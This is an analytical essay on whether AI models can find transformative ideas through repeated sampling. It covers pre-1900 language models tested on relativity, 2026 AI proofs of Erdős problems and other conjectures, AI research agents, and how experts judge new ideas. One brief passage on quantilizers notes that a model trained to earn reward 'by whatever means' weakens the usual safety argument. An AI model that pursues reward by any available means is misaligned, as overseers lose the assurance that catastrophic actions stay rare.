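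Hla also gave the model the thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration. Choosing this example took hindsight. If a physicist in 1907 could have started from any of 1,000 puzzles, naming the right one supplies about 10 bits of information. That help makes the model's failure more striking, and would have made a success less impressive.

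The failures may only show that the models are weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of them, and a modern model for comparison, on two sets of multiple-choice school science questions. Guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla's base model) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
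| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions probably involve science from after the models' cutoffs, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. We can't learn whether a stronger model could find relativity from a model that scores no better than chance on the harder school questions. We would also learn almost nothing from a few failed attempts if the success rate were anywhere near 1 in 300,000.

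Part of the weakness comes from the training text. Old books have to be scanned, and the software makes many mistakes transcribing them. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, although simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. They think they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Talkie's data are also mostly English, whereas much of the physics that Einstein read was in German or French.

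A success would be hard to trust, because later text easily gets into the data. Libraries misdate books, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. An earlier version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and described his legislation. The later version still has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of one of Hla's models, the standard GPT-1900 includes some data from after 1900, so this version started from a cleaner base.

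Very little leakage would spoil the test. One part in 10 million of Talkie's training text is 26,000 tokens, which is longer than Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. A prompt about moving bodies and the speed of light would probably bring out the leaked text.

Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias instead of modern instruction data, but then had Anthropic's Claude score the model's responses. After this training, one version of Talkie answered in lists, like a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word in their model's training responses, apart from common function words, to come from a source passage written before 1913.

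Both teams checked their cutoffs by measuring the probability their models assigned to descriptions of historical events. Events after the cutoff got lower probabilities, as expected, but this is weak evidence that no later text leaked into the training data. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applied a similar check to a model trained on classical Chinese text from before 1840. The probabilities fell gradually, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles in the training data become scarce after 1820. Other models of old text showed a similar decline, including one whose training data contained the history used in the test. The check can show that the training data contains little about a period, but it can't rule out a small leak, such as a few pages on relativity.

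The cutoff date also affects what a success would mean. With Hassabis's proposed cutoff of 1911, the data would include special relativity and Einstein's first papers on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. The model would start with most of what Zahavy calls the jump and mainly have to find the mathematics. A cutoff of 1904 would better test whether a model can produce the assumptions themselves.

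The clearest evidence so far that these models can go beyond their text comes from a simpler task, writing short computer programs. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. In one case, the examples included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to write the decoding function. All the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples, but larger models solved more problems.

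## Repeated sampling and checking in current systems

Giving Talkie 100 attempts at each programming problem was a small example of repeated sampling. Other researchers have tried it with much stronger models on tasks ranging from software repairs to open problems in mathematics.

### How success grows with the number of samples

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled many solutions to each problem and counted it as solved if any of them was right. One benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one sample. With 250 samples, this weaker model fixed 56%, more than the 43% fixed by the best system that made only one attempt.

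This is a big gain, but much less than the 3/p rule would give if all the faults were equally hard. With p = 15.9%, 19 samples should have repaired 95% of them. After 250 samples, 44% were still broken, because the model almost never repairs some kinds of fault. Brown and colleagues found that coverage can often be described by an exponentiated power law,

coverage = e^(−a/nᵇ),

where n is the number of samples and a and b are positive constants. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench results has a b of about 0.21 and reaches 95% at about 27 million samples. Two points can't support an extrapolation that long, but it gives an idea of how slowly the last successes come.

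High coverage is most useful in coding and formal proofs, where a program can pick out the correct answer. On tasks without such a checker, Brown and colleagues chose among the samples by majority vote or with a reward model. The results of both methods stopped improving after several hundred samples, although further sampling kept producing correct answers.

Some claims also take much less work to check than others. In 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a short route through 24,978 places in Sweden, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts. Anyone could confirm the route's length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

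### Samples that repeat one another

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from specialists in language processing. More than 100 researchers took part. Reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from the model rated its ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible. But to get the model's ideas, the team generated about 4,000 candidates for each topic, and only about 200 were left after they removed near-duplicates. New ideas became rarer as the model generated more candidates.

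The 3/p rule holds for any independent draws, even if some are duplicates, as long as p is the model's own success rate. However, duplicates are a reason not to estimate p from a headcount of people. The work of 300,000 researchers overlaps, but presumably not so much that 19 out of 20 of them could be left out.

Suppose that 1 distinct idea in 300,000 is transformative. A 95% chance of finding one then takes 900,000 distinct ideas. If one draw in 20 always produced a new idea, this would take 18 million draws. If the number of distinct ideas instead grew as a power of the number of draws, 200 distinct ideas in 4,000 draws would imply an exponent of 0.64, and the search would take about 2 billion draws. If the model had only about 200 ideas on the topic, no number of draws would be enough. New ideas become scarcer as sampling continues, so 18 million looks optimistic, though varying the topic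 and the prompt should help. Two ideas with nearly the same summary can also turn into quite different projects.

Using several models may add less variety than hoped. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Metaphors are very different from research ideas, but models may be producing similar results in mathematics too. On November 23, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the two proofs as independent. The coincidence may mean that the models have similar abilities, or just that both companies worked on the same famous problems.

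### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a set of 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems on the website he runs. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human's solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

To solve a problem, a system has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The models had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers but no internet access. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

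According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. Over all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
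| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| Most of the others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra's 14 successes came from only five problems. If all 192 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread over about a dozen. Most problems seem to be either well within Astra's reach or some way outside it, and repeated attempts make little difference to either kind. However, Epoch AI tried most of the unsolved problems only two to five times. Three failures in a row rule out only a success rate above about 63%, so a few of these problems may just need more attempts.

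The successful attempts cost less than $5,400 altogether, under 3% of the total, and nearly all the rest went to failed attempts. Only attempts that cost more than $300 each solved problems 1, 548 and 571, so running longer attempts helped, as did running more of them.

Some of the failures may also be failures to formalize a proof. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive from scratch a deep result that the written proof could cite.

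By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a newer OpenAI model. Epoch AI's list includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so its total isn't comparable with Astra's score. Still, it suggests that using a better model can achieve more than spending another $200,000 on draws from an older one.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answered one problem, the success rate was about 9%. This rate isn't comparable with Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems, because OpenAI chose which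 results to publish and didn't require a Lean proof for each.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT would treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Even if the claim is true, an agent can try and abandon many approaches with that much computing, so a single prompt may involve a lot of selection.

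Giving the number of problems was an improvement on OpenAI's August announcement of ten mathematical results by GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI had acknowledged failures on other major problems without saying how many. Ten successes in 20 attempts would mean a rarity of 1 bit, while ten in 10,000 would mean about 10 bits.

Many of the October results still need checking. About a third came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at 42% of the main results. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others.

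Checking is becoming much faster, though. In September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, which grew to more than 500 pages, was formally verified only in November 2026.

Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, contain different proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so people who read the paper to understand the solution may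 have read the wrong proof.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature.

The proofs can also be very hard to read. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that this proof has a Lean certificate, but that hardly anyone had understood it or any of the other proofs when they came out. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked on the conjecture for many years and found the paper impossible to read without AI.

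### Answers and new frameworks

All of these systems were answering questions that somebody else had asked, as Wolf's excellent students do. Valiant's hypothesis is 47 years old and the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is 167. None of the results so far is generally agreed to have changed the basic theory or method of a field.

Some of them combine existing ideas. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's August results combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Transformative work can also combine existing ideas, as relativity did, so this doesn't settle how important the result is.

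The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case of an answer without an explanation. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced on November 20, 2026 that he had produced it with Claude. Its 17 million lines of Lean code passed several independent checks, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. There was no readable version, and the mathematician Terence Tao said that "we’ve learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

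That verdict may not last. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that by early December people had cut the code to 300,000 lines, and in one version to 76,000, and that some leading mathematicians were starting to understand the argument. James Maynard, who, like Tao, won the Fields Medal, thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

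There are also signs of new methods. Moshkovitz says the Unique Games proof introduces a bizarre new code, unlike those researchers in the area normally use. In October OpenAI's model found a faster way to multiply matrices, using what Aaronson calls a completely different approach. Root.cz reports that many of the results from November share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers in any number of dimensions. A framework that solves many old problems and is adopted by other mathematicians could well count as a change in the basic method of a field. But this one was only days old when Root.cz reported on it, and the proofs had no publicly documented review by independent mathematicians.

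Results in physics are much weaker. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens on quantum gravity without reaching a realistic theory. Physics also depends on experiments, which can't be run thousands of times a day as a proof checker can.

### Research questions without a checker

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers no program can grade. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions.

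The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data sets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They spent less than half of their API credits. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

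The agents regularly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing drafts. Poor judging therefore wasn't the main problem, and correctly rejecting a draft can't help much if the next one repeats the same mistake.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The results are also weak evidence about low success rates. If one run in 100 produced an acceptable paper, it would take 300 runs to have a 95% chance of getting one, at a cost of up to $900,000 in API credits. The original authors would then have to review all 300 papers.

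### Selection during training

Counting only the attempts a user makes leaves out the selection that happened during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists pre-training and reinforcement learning among the methods behind the model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of the kinds that earn a reward. If this made a type of discovery 1,000 times as likely, one that had turned up once in 300,000 attempts would turn up once in 300 for a user.

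In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts at each. This suggests that the training mostly reduces the number of attempts needed and may even narrow the range of solutions. Mingjie Liu and colleagues disagreed later that year, because longer training had produced solutions to problems that the original model never solved, however often it tried. Both experiments used problems far easier than the Unique Games Conjecture.

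Astra's success therefore doesn't show that a lightly optimized model of human output would be enough. A quantilizer built on Astra would still satisfy Taylor's bound relative to Astra's own outputs. But catastrophes were expected to be rare because humans seldom attempt them, and that reason is weaker for a model trained to get results by whatever means earn a reward.

### Recognizing a transformative idea early

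Experts have sometimes taken decades to accept a major advance. Einstein proposed light quanta in 1905, and some of the best judges in the world doubted the idea even though they knew how able he was. When Planck and three colleagues recommended him for the Prussian Academy of Sciences in 1913, they asked the members not to hold the idea against him, since a bold thinker is sometimes wrong. Robert Millikan confirmed Einstein's equation for the photoelectric effect in 1916 but still rejected the theory behind it. Most physicists accepted light quanta only after Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments in 1923.

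Wegener proposed his theory of moving continents in 1912, and most geologists rejected it until the 1960s. They had good reason, because the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. A judge who marks a theory down for a real mistake can still be wrong about the theory. By contrast, Röntgen's X-rays were accepted within weeks, since many laboratories already had the equipment to produce them.

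Reviewers disagree even about ordinary papers. The AI conference NeurIPS gave some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, half of the variation in scores was subjective, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

If half of the variation in one reviewer's scores is subjective, the correlation between the score and what reviewers agree on is √0.5, or about 0.71. The central case would then require a score that only 1 output in 10 billion reaches, by the earlier calculation for noisy judges. Averaging three reviewers' scores would raise the correlation to 0.87, and the required score would be one that 1 output in 10 million reaches. Averaging doesn't correct errors that all the reviewers share, such as the one most physicists made about light quanta.

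Reviewers can also agree about a paper without predicting its later importance. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the 2014 experiment, checked seven years later how often other papers had cited the submissions. Review scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones, so the reviewers were better at recognizing poor papers than at picking out the best.

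Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero found something similar in 2015 with 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Manuscripts that reviewers scored higher generally went on to get more citations. But the journals rejected all 14 of the manuscripts that became the most cited, 12 of them without peer review. The journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, so a random choice would also often have missed all 14. Still, the result gives no sign that editors can spot the top 2%, let alone the top 1 in 300,000.

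Computer models can predict a paper's influence better once other scientists have reacted to it. In 2021 James Weis and Joseph Jacobson described a system that makes this prediction from the network of citations and authors growing around a paper. In a retrospective test, it picked out 19 of 20 important biotechnologies. The system is meant to identify the top 5% of papers, so it could supply at most 4.3 of the 18.2 bits. It would also have little data on a manuscript that a model had just generated, because nobody would have cited it yet.

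The most reliable way to test an idea is to carry it out. In a 2025 follow-up study, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a person or a model. Ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the apparent advantage of the model's ideas disappeared. At that rate, testing 900,000 ideas would take about 45,000 years of full-time work.
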